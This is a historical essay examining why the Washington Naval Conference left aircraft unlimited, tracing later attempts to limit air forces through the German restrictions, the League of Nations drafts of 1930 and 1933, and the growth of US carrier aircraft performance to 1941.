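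The experts also compiled tables of the five powers' air strength, which *Aviation* published a week after the report. The tables listed authorised and actual strength separately and included reserve aircraft as well as those in active service. So military aircraft could be counted, at least from governments' own declarations, which the naval limits also relied on. As the tables' categories show, an agreement would have had to specify whether it limited authorised or existing aircraft, and how it treated aircraft in storage.

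### Ways of measuring an air force

A tonnage limit on battleships worked fairly well because tonnage tracked fighting power and no one could hide it. A limit on aircraft in 1921 needed a measure with both properties. The five obvious candidates were the number of aircraft, their engine power, the weight they could lift, the number of airmen, and the money spent. Each had its own weakness, and all of them shared the one that the experts identified.

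A limit on the number of aircraft is the simplest to declare and the easiest to understand. But it treats a light scout and a heavy bomber as equals, which gives governments a reason to build the largest machines they can. Delegates at Geneva were still discussing this problem in April 1927, according to *Question of Limitation* (1927), and looked favourably on a Swedish proposal to limit numbers and horsepower together.

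A limit on total horsepower removes the advantage of building large aircraft, but it encourages governments to have many small ones instead. It also doesn't limit how well the aircraft perform. The *Eighth Annual Report of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics* (1922), from the American government's research body for flight, included technical papers on wing sections, propellers, drag and engine performance, all of which offered ways to get more speed or load from the same horsepower. A country that stayed exactly at its limit could have had a much stronger air force ten years later.

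**Lift**, the weight that a fleet of aircraft can carry, is the measure closest to the weight of bombs it can drop. The powers would have needed an agreed way to measure it, since a pilot can trade load for fuel and an overloaded aeroplane may still take off from a long field. They had solved a similar problem for ships by defining standard displacement. But lift would have meant little for fighters, whose value lies in speed and climb, and it does not distinguish bombs from mail.

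A limit on airmen might have been harder to evade than a limit on aircraft, because governments publish the size of their armed services and pilots take longer to train than aircraft take to build. But a country could still have drawn on civil pilots and on reservists who flew for airlines until war came.

A limit on military air spending would have been an unreliable way to limit aircraft, even though parliaments vote budgets in public. The same sum buys different amounts of aircraft in different countries, and a government can support aviation without calling it military, for example by subsidizing an airline. A treaty that counted such subsidies would be regulating airlines, while one that left them out would let a government move its spending to the civil side and stay within the limit.

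The case against limiting the number of aircraft, their engine power and lift, personnel, or spending therefore depends entirely on whether civil aircraft and pilots can be used in war. If they can, a country could get around all of these limits through civil aviation.

### How convertible were civil aeroplanes in 1922?

The American plan's claim about converting civil aircraft was narrower than the experts' and is easier to defend. According to the plan's note, naval aircraft could be adapted from "special types of commercial aircraft", which suggests that only some civil machines would do. The experts, at least as the cable summarised them, spoke of aeroplanes that a country could easily convert, without that qualification.

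There is good evidence in the trade press of the time that aircraft could move between civil and military use. The issue of *Aviation* with the air strength tables also introduced two Huff-Daland biplanes, a three-seat commercial aeroplane and a two-seat Army trainer. The same issue described a new Fokker transport for ten passengers and their baggage, powered by a 400-horsepower Liberty engine, which American factories had built in large numbers for the war. Ten passengers weigh about 1,600 pounds, which lies between the two heaviest sizes of bomb that the Army dropped on the *Ostfriesland*. The US Army bought two of these Fokkers. Military aircraft also went into civil use. The American airline Aeromarine carried passengers in former Navy patrol flying boats, which could presumably have been converted back.

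An airliner that can lift a heavy bomb still needs racks, a release mechanism, a bombsight and, above all, a practised crew before it can serve as a bomber. In the 1921 tests, trained crews often missed a slow ship, and an airline pilot with a few days' instruction would have done worse.

The convertibility argument is much weaker for carrier aircraft. In 1921 only the lightest aircraft could land on a ship. A carrier aeroplane had to take off and stop in a very short distance and fit into a hangar below the deck, and a ten-passenger transport could do none of this. Flying boats and floatplanes did not need a deck, but they did not fly from carriers either. Civil aircraft were therefore least able to replace carrier aircraft, which a treaty already limiting carriers would most naturally have limited. The argument does not explain why the delegates did not limit the number of aircraft in each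 ship, a rule that would not have required counting airliners.

The size of the civil fleets also matters, because it limited how many aeroplanes a country could convert to military use. The United States had few civil aeroplanes. NACA reported in November 1922 that the design and performance of military and naval aeroplanes had improved substantially over the past year, while commercial aviation had made "very little headway". It attributed the slow commercial progress to a lack of airways, landing fields, and any federal system for regulating and licensing aircraft and their operators, rather than to technology.

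France's merchant air fleet, by contrast, had grown from 46 aeroplanes to 258 in three years, and all of them were in use on regular transport services, according to Aviation. But aeroplanes on scheduled routes are among the easiest civil aircraft to count.

The two countries therefore support the experts in different ways. France already had civil aircraft to convert. The United States had few, but in December 1921 nobody could have told a foreign government exactly how few, because the US government kept no register of civil aircraft. Underwriters' Laboratories, a private testing body that worked for insurers, compiled the first American list of pilots and aircraft, which came out in early 1922. Congress did not create a federal registration system until 1926.

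The experts overstated how many warplanes the civil fleets of 1922 could supply, but they were right that civil and military aircraft were closely related and that the civil fleets might grow very quickly. That possible growth mattered a good deal because the treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936.

Their conclusion does not follow from these facts alone. Because civil aircraft could be converted to military use, countries could probably have evaded a limit to some extent, but the conference accepted imperfect limits elsewhere. On the morning of the carrier session, Kato told the committee that it should consider large merchant ships if the cruiser limits were to be effective. Hughes agreed that the matter was important but postponed it. The delegates later dealt with merchant ships in Article XIV rather than abandon limits on warships. They could have drafted a similar rule against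 fitting bomb racks to airliners.

The experts had a possible answer to this. A merchant ship with a few 6-inch guns could chase other merchant ships, but it was no threat to a battleship or a proper cruiser. A civil aeroplane with a heavy bomb might do nearly as much damage as a military bomber with the same bomb. If so, converted ships weakened a naval limit only slightly, while converted aeroplanes could have made an air limit meaningless. How far this was true depended on how well crews and equipment could be improvised in a hurry, which nobody had yet tried.

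### The conference's other reasons

The participants gave convertibility as their reason. Historians and contemporaries have suggested, or supplied evidence for, several others, and these reasons are not mutually exclusive.

The simplest reason is that the governments had come to Washington to stop paying for battleships. Harding's opening address dwelt on debt and what he called the "hard facts of excessive cost". The fifteen unfinished American ships had already cost $330 million, an average of $22 million each. The president's estimate for all US naval aviation in 1922–23 was $17 million, and a House committee cut that to $7,866,500, as Aviation reported in April 1922. Even the higher figure was less than the average already spent on one unfinished battleship, so a limit on aircraft would have saved very little.

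Hughes had also designed the conference to finish quickly. In his speech he recalled that the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907 had discussed armaments but produced only resolutions asking governments to study the matter further, and he wanted no more investigations. He chose naval armament because the powers could deal with it "most promptly and effectively", and he advised them to settle first what they could agree on and avoid subjects that would divide them. Aircraft were the sort of subject he meant to avoid, because they had no accepted measure or agreed starting figures and involved armies as well as navies.

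The choice of measure goes back to the Navy Department's preparations for the conference. According to a Kansas State University account, soon after Harding sent out the invitations in July 1921, Assistant Secretary Theodore Roosevelt Jr. asked the General Board to define a "naval unit" and work out the fair relative strength of the five navies. The board, made up of senior officers, had urged the country in February to keep building battleships. The administration sometimes ignored its advice, so the board cannot have settled the matter by itself. But a department that begins by looking for a unit for comparing fleets will naturally end up counting ships.

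In his speech, Hughes quoted the Russian emperor's proposal of 1898, which complained that weapons regarded as the last word of science were "destined to-morrow to lose all value" through some new discovery. Hughes used the passage to argue against the expense of arms races, but it applied equally well to a treaty that fixed the number of battleships for fifteen years and did not limit aircraft, the newest means of sinking them.

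The American government also wanted civil aviation to grow. NACA expected aircraft to prove more revolutionary than the railway or the motor car, and it urged the government to help with regulations, airways and landing fields, as it had once helped the railways with land. Harding commended these recommendations when he sent NACA's report to Congress in December 1922. It would have been strange for his administration to accept an international limit on aeroplanes when it wanted more of them. The report came some months after the treaty, so it cannot prove what the delegates were thinking in 1921. But the wish to protect a young industry fits closely with the experts' reasoning, which only works if a limit on civil aircraft is out of the question.

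The armed services had their own interest in the matter. By law, four of the twelve members of NACA came from the Army and Navy, and in 1922 they included the chiefs of both air arms. The officers who wanted better warplanes were also advising the president to support civil flying. The experts who told the conference that it could not limit military aircraft came from the same profession, and a limit would have restricted their own services. Nobody on the committee therefore had much reason to look hard for a limit that might work, though this does not show that the experts' advice was dishonest.

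In *Aerial Bombardment*, Royse (1928) turned this suspicion into a general theory. He studied attempts to regulate war from the mid-nineteenth century onwards and concluded that no modern power had willingly accepted a limit on an effective weapon when the limit would have weakened that power. Conferences banned poison, which endangered the army that used it, and the dropping of explosives from early balloons, which could hardly hit anything. Rules that would have put a country at a disadvantage failed. The United States refused to give up privateering in 1856 because its small navy might need private raiders, and Britain withdrew from work on rules for irregular troops in 1874 because it thought the rules would favour countries with conscript armies. Royse counted the Washington Conference among his examples.

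His theory fits the submarine debate well. Britain wanted to abolish the weapon that had hurt it most, and countries that expected to need submarines refused. The theory fits battleships badly, since the United States gave up thirteen of the fifteen powerful capital ships it was building. Royse could reply that a proportional cut left the navies' relative strength unchanged. But then a proportional cut in aircraft should have been acceptable too, and the theory no longer explains why the powers treated battleships and aircraft differently.

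In his introduction to Royse's book, Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy suggested a more specific motive. If the nations sank every warship and combat aeroplane, he reasoned, the country with the largest merchant fleet could arm it and rule the sea, and the country with the most commercial aircraft could command the air. On this view, a limit on military aircraft alone would have favoured France over the United States, whose civil air fleet had barely started. The American note about commercial aircraft is consistent with this reasoning but does not include it, and Fisher was writing six years later.

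The order of events favours the conference's design as the explanation. On the opening day, almost seven weeks before the experts reported, the Americans had ruled out a limit on aircraft. The experts' reason, convertibility, then spared the delegations from having to defend the omission. Convertibility probably did matter to the experts, and it would have been a serious problem for any treaty covering land-based bombers. But it was a poor reason to ignore carrier aircraft, which were most likely left out because the men who set the carrier total were thinking about ships.

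### Salmond's objection

Salmond was among those at the conference who were uneasy with the result. In his report of July 1922, he complained that the battleship's "most formidable enemy" remained free to develop. He was a judge of the Supreme Court of New Zealand and had no armed service of his own to protect. His readers had paid for a battlecruiser, HMS *New Zealand*, as a gift to the Royal Navy, and were about to lose her under the treaty.

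Salmond's criticism was that the treaty froze battleship development while aircraft could improve every year. A government learns little from a ratio between navies if something outside the ratio can sink the ships on both sides. Salmond did not claim that aircraft had made battleships useless, and elsewhere in the report he described with some satisfaction the two new ones that Britain could still build.

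He offered no remedy, however. He wrote that a limit "was not found possible" and did not dispute the finding or ask whether the conference might have limited carrier aircraft alone. He also regretted how countries would use aircraft in war. On that subject, the conference did pass a resolution for a commission of jurists to consider changes in the laws of war, and the commission later drafted rules of air warfare at The Hague. U.S. Naval War College (1921) reprinted the resolution with the treaties.

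## Could aircraft have been limited?

Governments' attempts to limit aircraft between 1919 and 1934 are the best test of whether the experts at Washington were right that a limit was unworkable. The Allies imposed limits on Germany after the First World War, the League of Nations drafted a general limit in 1930, and Britain proposed another in 1933. Only the limits on Germany took effect. Under them, inspectors could count aircraft and separate civil from military ones, but only with a definition so strict that it held back airlines. The later plans had gaps in their treatment of civil aircraft, but they failed mostly for political reasons.

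### The ban on German military aviation

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have any military or naval air force. The US State Department's *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)* reprints the terms, which gave Germany two months to discharge its airmen and three months to hand over its military aircraft and their engines, bombs and bomb-aiming equipment. Germany could not build or import aircraft of any kind for six months, and the Allies later extended that ban until May 1922.

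The treaty did not define a military aircraft, so an Allied control commission had to decide which aircraft Germans could keep flying. By 31 March 1921 it had approved 135 civil aircraft, of which 122 were former military aircraft now used by airlines, surveyors and weather stations, according to Vocke's history of the German civil aircraft register, *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (1981).

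German firms evaded the commission in many ways. They cut the approval stamps out of damaged aircraft and put them into better ones of the same type, and they forged engine numbers. During inspections they left approved aircraft in front of the hangar and hid newer ones in the buildings next door. They also kept building aircraft, and by February 1922 the commission had listed 190 that were finished or under construction in breach of the ban. About 100 of these were Junkers F 13s, small all-metal airliners.

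The makers argued that the commission had approved these types as civil, and the Allies agreed to take a quarter of the aircraft and release the rest when the ban ended. By then, many of the F 13s were in Danzig, the Netherlands, Colombia or the United States.

The commission could count aircraft by maker and type, but it could not stop Germany from building them or inspect factories abroad. The German government paid the surviving firms to move production to other countries. Junkers went to Russia and Sweden, Dornier to Switzerland and Italy, and Rohrbach to Denmark. Firms could move because the treaty limited only one country. A treaty covering all the main aircraft-building states would have left them fewer places to go.

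### The nine rules of 1922

In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, unless Germany met several demands. One was to accept in advance whatever distinction they made between civil and military aircraft. They settled on nine rules, which Germany accepted a year later. Papers Past's *German Air Traffic*, a press report of July 1922, carried a summary by the French air minister, Laurent Eynac. An aeroplane counted as military, and was therefore illegal in Germany, if it could do any of the following:

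- fly without a pilot, or take military fittings;
- climb to 4,000 metres;
- fly at more than 170 kilometres an hour (106 mph);
- carry more than a set amount of petrol;
- carry a load of more than 600 kilograms.

A British minister also mentioned engine power in a 1923 answer recorded in Hansard. The rules limited airships by volume too, with a maximum of 30,000 cubic metres for rigid airships. The last two rules required Germany to declare its aircraft factories, register every aircraft, pilot and student pilot, and hold only as many spare engines and parts as civil flying needed. An Allied Committee of Guarantee supervised all this.

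The Allies dealt with convertibility in Germany by classifying aircraft by performance. An aircraft too slow and weak to make a useful bomber was civil, and anything better was military, even if it only carried passengers. Germany would therefore have no civil aircraft that could be converted into a good warplane.

The rules hurt airlines. Papers Past's *German Aircraft*, which reprints a London newspaper's report, says the rules made almost every commercial aircraft designed since the war useless. The ten-passenger Fokker described in the American trade press in January 1922 supports this, since its passengers alone weighed about 725 kilograms and the limit was 600 kilograms including the crew.

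Felix Kasinger, who spoke for the German manufacturers and had an obvious interest in looser rules, also objected that the rules made flying more dangerous. An airliner needs spare power for bad weather, and the airlines' international association advised that two-thirds of full power should be enough for normal flight. Top speed rises roughly with the cube root of power, so an airliner limited to 170 km/h at full power would cruise at about 149 km/h on two-thirds of it. To offer a faster service, a German airline would have had to use its reserve power.

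In March 1924 the German government asked for changes to the restrictions because aviation had advanced since 1922. According to Hansard's *German Aviation Restrictions*, Allied experts heard the German case and unanimously recommended new figures, which the Allies sent to Berlin in June 1925. The speed limit, measured at a height of 2,000 metres, rose from 170 to 180 km/h, and the load limit rose from 600 to 900 kilograms.

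Even the new load limit was tight. Ten passengers and two crew weigh about 870 kilograms, so the Fokker of 1922 would have had 30 kilograms left for instruments and baggage. According to the Northern Advocate's *German Aeronautics* (1925), Berlin newspapers quoted German chancellor Hans Luther as refusing the revised rules. The newspapers also published a statement that the Allies only wanted to throttle German competition.

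Civil aircraft had thus passed the load limit before it came into force, and they would soon have passed the speed limit too. The Boeing 247, an American airliner that entered service in 1933, cruised at about 300 km/h. A performance limit could still have been useful, because military aircraft improved as well, and a fair bomber by the standards of 1922 would have been an easy target for the fighters of 1933. The Allies could have kept the rules working by raising the limits as the best warplanes improved. But their one revision took over a year, even with a defeated country on the other side, and equal powers would probably have taken longer.

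The Allies gave up the rules in 1926 because their relations with Germany had changed. The Locarno treaties of October 1925 had confirmed Germany's western frontiers and prepared for its entry into the League of Nations. UK Parliament's *Protocol constituting an Agreement for the application of Article 198* (1926) shows that Germany and five Allied powers signed the new air agreement on 7 May. The committee that supervised the rules closed on 1 September, a week before Germany joined the League, according to the US State Department's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)*.

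The ban on a German air force remained. Over six years, no more than 36 members of the armed forces could hold pilot's licences, and Germany had to keep lists of its aircraft factories, engines and pilots for the League. But no rule now limited the speed or size of German civil aircraft.

Germany evaded the remaining ban partly by training military pilots in secret at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, and in March 1935 it announced that it had an air force. It also made use of civil designs, such as the Junkers 52, which Lufthansa flew as an airliner from 1932. German crews bombed with a military version in Spain in 1936. The Washington experts' fear was therefore reasonable for large aircraft, though Germany soon replaced the Junkers with aircraft designed as bombers.

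### Number and horsepower

From 1926 to 1930 the League's Preparatory Commission drafted a treaty for a general disarmament conference. Germany was a member, and the commission drew on the old German rules when it studied how to separate civil from military aviation.

The draft, printed in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1932), would have limited the number of each country's military aeroplanes and the total horsepower of their engines. It covered aircraft in service and, by a vote of nine to eight, complete aircraft in immediate reserve. Germany objected that a country could still stockpile unassembled aircraft.

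Together, the limits on the number of aircraft and their total horsepower closed loopholes that either limit would have left open on its own. Suppose a country could have 500 aircraft with a total of 200,000 horsepower, an average of 400 each. If it built 100 bombers of 1,000 horsepower, the other 400 aircraft would have to share the remaining 100,000 horsepower, an average of only 250 each.

The tables also had an optional column for aircraft on carriers. A government that filled it in would have accepted the limit that the Washington Treaty lacked.

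#### Measuring an engine

The commission left a blank in Article 27 where the rule for measuring horsepower should have gone. France had suggested a rule that the International Air Navigation Commission already used, which took an engine's average power over two nonstop one-hour runs in dry air at 15°C and normal sea-level pressure. Britain and Canada did not believe any horsepower standard would work as a basis for limitation. The United States thought engine technology was changing too quickly to choose a method before the conference met. The commission left the question to a committee of experts, which reported in 1931. The League listed separate proposals by some of the committee's members, which suggests that they did not agree on everything.

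The problem was that an engine's power varies with altitude. It depends mainly on how much air the engine takes in, and the air at 4,000 metres is only about two-thirds as dense as at sea level. An ordinary engine that gives 400 horsepower on the ground gives roughly 250 at that height. A supercharger, a pump that compresses the air before it enters the engine, can make up the loss. The French test would have rated the two engines the same, although the supercharged one gave about 60 per cent more power at the height where a bomber might fly.

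An engine's power also depends on its fuel and how long it has to run. Better petrol lets an engine run at higher pressure without damage, and any engine can produce more power for a few minutes at take-off than it can sustain for an hour. A government could therefore have declared a modest power figure in peacetime and run the same engines harder in war.

Even a perfect measure of horsepower would not have limited performance. In level flight at a given height, an aeroplane's top speed follows roughly this relation:

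v ∝ (P / D)^(1/3)

Here v is top speed, P is engine power, and D is the aeroplane's drag area, a measure of how much its size and shape resist the air. Halving the drag area or doubling the power makes the aeroplane about 26 per cent faster. In the 1930s designers greatly reduced drag with smooth metal skins and retractable wheels, and a horsepower limit would not have stopped them.

Tonnage had a similar weakness, since it did not measure a ship's speed or the quality of her guns, but the naval powers used it anyway. Horsepower was a worse measure because it varied with altitude and fuel. Even so, the powers could have agreed on a definition, as they had for tonnage, checked sample engines, and added a separate figure for power at altitude. The British and Canadian objection therefore shows that a horsepower limit would have been crude, but not that it was impossible.

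Britain preferred to limit spending on military aircraft and their equipment. It feared that aircraft would become far larger, costlier and more destructive, and it regretted that the commission did not adopt a budget limit. Five delegations voted for the proposal, six voted against it, and thirteen abstained.

#### Civil aircraft in the 1930 draft

Article 28 of the League draft placed restrictions on civil aircraft like those the Washington Treaty had placed on merchant ships. It banned peacetime preparations for arming civil aircraft, barred governments from asking for military features in them, and forbade subsidies to airlines set up mainly for military purposes. Military pilots and aircraft lent to airlines would count towards the country's limits.

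The commission weakened the article by not requiring governments to control private firms. It said the text only barred governments from encouraging the adaptation of civil aircraft for war. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on any adaptation, but the final article did not include it. Governments also wanted to avoid holding back civil aviation, a concern the American government also had in 1922.

### The British draft of 1933

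The disarmament conference opened at Geneva in February 1932. A year later it had agreed on very little, and on 16 March 1933 Britain proposed a complete treaty. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933) gave a number of aeroplanes for each country, which the Preparatory Commission had left out.

| Maximum number of military aeroplanes | Countries |
|---|---|
| 500 | Britain, France, Italy, Japan, Soviet Union, United States |
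| 200 | Czechoslovakia, Poland, Spain, Yugoslavia |
| 150 | Belgium, Netherlands, Romania |
| 100 | China, Turkey |
| 75 | Greece, Norway, Siam, Sweden, Switzerland |
| 50 | Denmark, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania |
| 25 | Finland, Portugal |

The limits covered armies, navies and air forces together, so a navy would have had to share its country's 500 aircraft with the other services. Each country could keep another 25 per cent in immediate reserve. The limits would have been a very deep cut for the United States, where Congress had authorised 1,000 aircraft for the Navy and 1,800 for the Army in 1926.

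Britain dropped horsepower and proposed limiting weight instead. No military aeroplane could weigh more than three tons empty, except troop carriers and flying boats, whose details governments would report each year. An annex defined empty weight as including the engines and fixed fittings, but not crew, fuel, oil, cooling liquid or military equipment. Weight was easier to check than horsepower, because an inspector only needed a scale and a list of parts. Countries would have destroyed half their heavier aircraft by 30 June 1936 and the rest by the end of the five-year treaty.

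The weight limit was aimed at heavy bombers and would have covered the Army's twin-engined Martins of 1921, which weighed over three tons empty. It would have restricted carrier aircraft much less, because they had to be small anyway. The Nakajima B5N, the torpedo bomber that Japan used against the American battleships at Pearl Harbor, weighed about 2.3 tons empty, so only the limit on numbers would have affected it.

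The draft also banned bombing from the air, except for "police purposes in certain outlying regions". It required a new Permanent Disarmament Commission to work out how to abolish military and naval aircraft, if governments could supervise civil aviation well enough to prevent its use in war. Otherwise the commission would work out the smallest number of aircraft each country needed.

#### The supervision of civil aviation

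The draft treaty would have created an international register of civil aircraft, run by the League. Governments would not license aircraft designed with war in mind. They would also report the route, home airfield and purpose of aircraft above a certain weight, which the draft left blank. League inspectors would have access to civil aircraft at all reasonable times, and could ask a government to suspend an aircraft's licence. If two-thirds of its members agreed, the Permanent Disarmament Commission could also investigate suspected breaches on a country's territory. The naval treaties had no comparable system of registration, inspection or investigation.

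Inspectors could easily have found bomb racks and gun mountings. It would have been harder to judge whether a large airliner with no military fittings was a potential bomber, and the draft lacked the performance limits that the Allies had used in Germany. The Boeing 247, one of the newest airliners of 1933, weighed about four tons empty, which was more than the draft allowed for a bomber.

Civil aircraft fit for war mattered more the lower the limit on military aircraft was. France had 258 merchant aeroplanes in the early 1920s. Had they all been fit for war, they would have added more than half to a force of 500, but only 13 per cent to one of 2,000. This explains why the draft made abolishing military aircraft depend on controlling civil ones. Some delegations went further in 1932–33 and proposed putting civil aviation under international control.

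Convertibility was thus a strong argument against deep cuts in air forces, but a much weaker one against moderate limits.

#### The American response

The American plan of 1921 rejected any limit on naval aircraft, but by 1933 the US government supported one. In *The Secretary of State to the American Delegate*, Hull told the American delegation that President Franklin Roosevelt thought the final goal must be to forbid all use of aircraft in land and sea war, and therefore saw the British plan as only a step. Roosevelt wanted the United States to have the same relative protection as other countries, and he let the delegation propose small amendments that did not weaken its general support for the plan.

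The telegram shows that the American government no longer treated convertibility as a reason not to limit aircraft. It does not prove that the Army, the Navy or Congress would have accepted 500 aircraft.

#### Why the draft failed

The table of aeroplanes leaves out Germany. Countries outside the table had to keep to the number they had on 1 January 1933, which for Germany was officially zero. Germany wanted equal rights in armaments, and France wanted guarantees of its security before it would disarm. In October 1933 Britain, France, Italy and the United States backed a revised plan that put off German equality for several years, and Germany left both the conference and the League. Japan had already announced in March, eleven days after Britain presented its draft, that it would leave the League. The conference faded out in 1934.

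Britain used bombers to control parts of its empire, particularly Iraq, and the police exception protected that practice. Other delegations disliked a rule that let Britain keep its bombers and go on using them.

The strongest evidence that politics caused the failure is that the rest of the treaty failed too. The British draft limited mobile guns to a calibre of 105 millimetres, tanks to 16 tons, and the armies of continental Europe to fixed numbers of men. Governments could measure a gun or weigh a tank without much trouble, yet those limits failed along with the ones on aircraft. Between 1934 and 1936, the powers also failed to agree on a separate air pact. According to the US State Department, Germany favoured or opposed the pact as it found convenient.

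Technical problems still had some effect. The powers never agreed on how to measure horsepower or which civil aircraft to supervise most closely, which gave governments that disliked limits a respectable reason to delay. By 1933 they had a plausible unit, a set of numbers and a plan for inspection, but nobody found out whether these would have worked between equal powers.

### Limits on use

Another approach was to regulate what aircraft could do in war without limiting their number. The commission of jurists that the Washington Conference had asked for met at The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923 and drafted a code of air warfare. Its members came from the five naval powers and the Netherlands. The code banned bombing meant to terrorise civilians or destroy private property, and allowed bombing only against military targets such as troops, depots, arms factories and military transport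 routes. No government ratified it.

Ratification would not have protected battleships, because a warship is a military target by any definition and an air force could have sunk one without breaking the rules. The jurists also accepted that countries would convert civil aircraft to military use, and Article 9 allowed a country at war to do so within its own jurisdiction but not on the high seas. The experts at Washington had thought such conversions would defeat any limit on numbers, but a code on the use of aircraft only had to regulate how they were done.

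### The eight-year conference

Article XXI of the Washington Treaty gave the naval powers another chance to reconsider aircraft. It required the United States to arrange a conference as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years, to consider what changes "possible technical and scientific developments" had made necessary. The conference could have addressed Salmond's complaint that the treaty froze the battleship while aircraft improved, but the article did not mention aircraft and required the powers only to meet.

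The eight years ended on 17 August 1931, but the five powers did not then hold a separate conference. They had already met in London in 1930, where they changed the rules on carriers but set no limit on aircraft.

By 1933 the powers were discussing air forces at Geneva and warships at their own naval conferences. The British draft disarmament convention of that year kept this division. It left the Washington and London limits on carriers as they were and put naval aircraft in a separate chapter with those of armies and air forces. By the time the naval powers met again in London in December 1935, the Geneva conference had collapsed, so the chapter on aircraft never took effect. The naval treaty that three of them signed the following March did not limit aircraft either.

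## How much more could a carrier do as aircraft improved?

The American carrier cap stayed at 135,000 tons from 1922 until the Washington Treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. Over roughly the same period, carrier aircraft doubled their speed and greatly increased their range, and crews learned to operate more of them from each ship. A crude measure of a carrier force's capability is the number of aircraft multiplied by the weapon load of each and the distance it could carry that load. By this measure, 135,000 tons of carriers could do about three times as much in 1941 as US Navy designers planned for in 1922, and more than five times as much as the Navy's carrier operations in the early 1920s would imply.

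Carriers could do more because of longer aircraft range, better ship design and better ways of handling aircraft on deck. Heavier weapons contributed almost nothing. An American torpedo plane of 1941 carried nearly the same load as one of 1922.

### What the tonnage was worth in 1922

In 1922 nobody had enough experience to know how many aircraft a carrier of a given size could operate. The Japanese *Hōshō* entered service that December with a standard displacement of roughly 7,500 tons. It held about 15 aircraft, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Covered Wagon*, or about two per thousand tons.

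American designers were planning for about the same number of aircraft per ton in *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. *Langley, Lex and Sara*, MacDonald's history for the magazine Naval Aviation News, quotes an October 1922 report by the draftsman Ernest Perham. He described a general feeling that each ship should carry 100 aircraft, two-thirds of them ready for use in the hangar and the rest in reserve. On a declared displacement of 33,000 tons, the ready aircraft also come to two per thousand tons. His office had drawn 18 hangar layouts, all in pencil, because it had no earlier ship to work from.

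The Navy's only carrier in service was USS *Langley*, a converted coal ship that could make about 15 knots and had a single lift between her hangar and flight deck. The first aircraft took off from her on 17 October 1922. The first landing came nine days later, and the aeroplane tipped onto its nose. She had no squadrons of her own for her first three years, and the Navy used her to test equipment and train pilots.

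Navypedia, a reference site on warships, lists 34 aircraft for *Langley* in 1924, including six seaplanes, but that is probably the number she had room for. By the usual account, she was operating about 14 in 1925. That is about 1.2 aircraft per thousand tons of her treaty displacement, which was about 11,500 tons.

Few of those aircraft could have damaged a large warship, because the light planes that could land on a deck could not lift a torpedo. The Navy's first purpose-built torpedo plane, the Douglas DT, reached a squadron in December 1922.

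### Better aircraft with the same torpedo

The table shows five aircraft that the US Navy bought to attack ships. Most of the figures come from the Navy's *Dictionary of American Naval Aviation Squadrons* (1995). It lacks top speeds for the DT-2, T4M-1 and SBD-1 and a range for the T4M-1, so those figures are the ones usually given in reference books. The BM-1's speed is that of its prototype, from the Glenn L. Martin Aviation Museum's *Martin Aircraft Specifications* (1998).

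| Aircraft | Entered service | Engine (horsepower) | Top speed (mph) | Weapon load (lb) | Range (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas DT-2, torpedo biplane | 1922 | 400 | about 100 | 1,835 | 269 |
| Martin T4M-1, torpedo biplane | 1928 | 525 | 114 | one torpedo | 363 |
| Martin BM-1, dive-bombing biplane | 1932 | 600 | 140 | 1,000 | 478 |
| Douglas TBD-1, torpedo monoplane | 1937 | 900 | 206 | 1,850 | 435 |
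| Douglas SBD-1, dive-bombing monoplane | 1940 | 1,000 | about 250 | 1,000 | 860 |

These figures are less precise than they look, because range depends on load, height and cruising speed, which the manuals did not always state. In *Aircraft Data*, the Navy historian's companion set of specifications, Elliott warns that some may contain discrepancies. There is a clear one for the TBD-1, as the *Dictionary* lists both its maximum range in miles and its fuel weight in pounds as 1,080. That much petrol is about 180 gallons, so the five-ton aircraft would have needed to fly six miles per gallon. Wikipedia's *Douglas TBD Devastator* gives 435 miles, or 2.4 miles per gallon, which is far more plausible for an aircraft carrying a torpedo. The two sources also differ on top speed, at 221 mph and 206 mph.

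Torpedo planes gained little in load because the torpedo's weight hardly changed. The newer aircraft also did not lift a larger share of their own weight. Crew, fuel and weapons made up 38 per cent of a loaded DT-2's weight and 37 per cent of a loaded SBD-5's, a later version of the dive bomber. Designers used most of their progress to make aircraft faster, stronger and able to fly farther.

#### Engines

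The DT's Liberty engine was water-cooled. By the late 1920s American firms were building air-cooled radial engines. The cylinders of a radial engine are arranged in a circle around the shaft so that passing air cools them, and the engine needs no radiator, cooling water or pipes to carry it.

Martin's torpedo planes became lighter with the switch to an air-cooled engine. The T3M-1 of 1926, with a 575-horsepower water-cooled engine, weighed 6,324 pounds empty. The T4M-1, with a 525-horsepower air-cooled engine, weighed 3,890. The T3M-1's weight includes two large floats, so the engine accounts for only part of the difference.

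More power alone would not have made the TBD twice as fast as the DT. Speed rises with the cube root of power, so going from 400 to 900 horsepower would have taken a 100-mph aeroplane only to about 131 mph. To reach more than 200 mph, Douglas also had to cut the drag area to between a quarter and a third of the DT's, after allowing for the thinner air in which the TBD reached its best speed.

#### Metal monoplanes

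The DT had a welded steel tube fuselage and wooden wings, according to All-Aero's *Douglas DT / L-W-F DT-2 / Wright SDW-1 / NAF DT-2* (2024). Like nearly all naval aircraft of its time, it was a biplane, with struts and wires holding one wing above the other. This arrangement gives a large wing area for little weight, which lets an aeroplane fly slowly enough to land on a ship, but the struts and wires cause heavy drag at speed. A metal wing can be stiff enough internally not to need them.

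The change from biplanes to monoplanes took most of the 1930s. In 1934 the Navy held a competition for a new torpedo bomber and had prototypes built of a Great Lakes biplane and a Douglas monoplane. The Douglas became the TBD, the Navy's first carrier monoplane. The Curtiss SBC dive bomber started as a monoplane but was redesigned as a biplane. Squadrons received it in July 1937, and it was the last biplane to enter Navy service.

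The Northrop BT-1, an all-metal dive bomber that the Navy ordered in 1934, led directly to the SBD after Northrop's firm became part of Douglas. The BT-1's wing area was 315 square feet, compared with 707 for the DT.

A heavier aircraft with a smaller wing has to fly faster to produce enough lift. Each square foot of wing supported about 10 pounds on the DT-2 and 32 pounds on the SBD-5. Since landing speed rises with the square root of this load, the SBD would have landed nearly 80 per cent faster without better wing flaps. Only a fast ship with strong arresting gear could operate such an aircraft.

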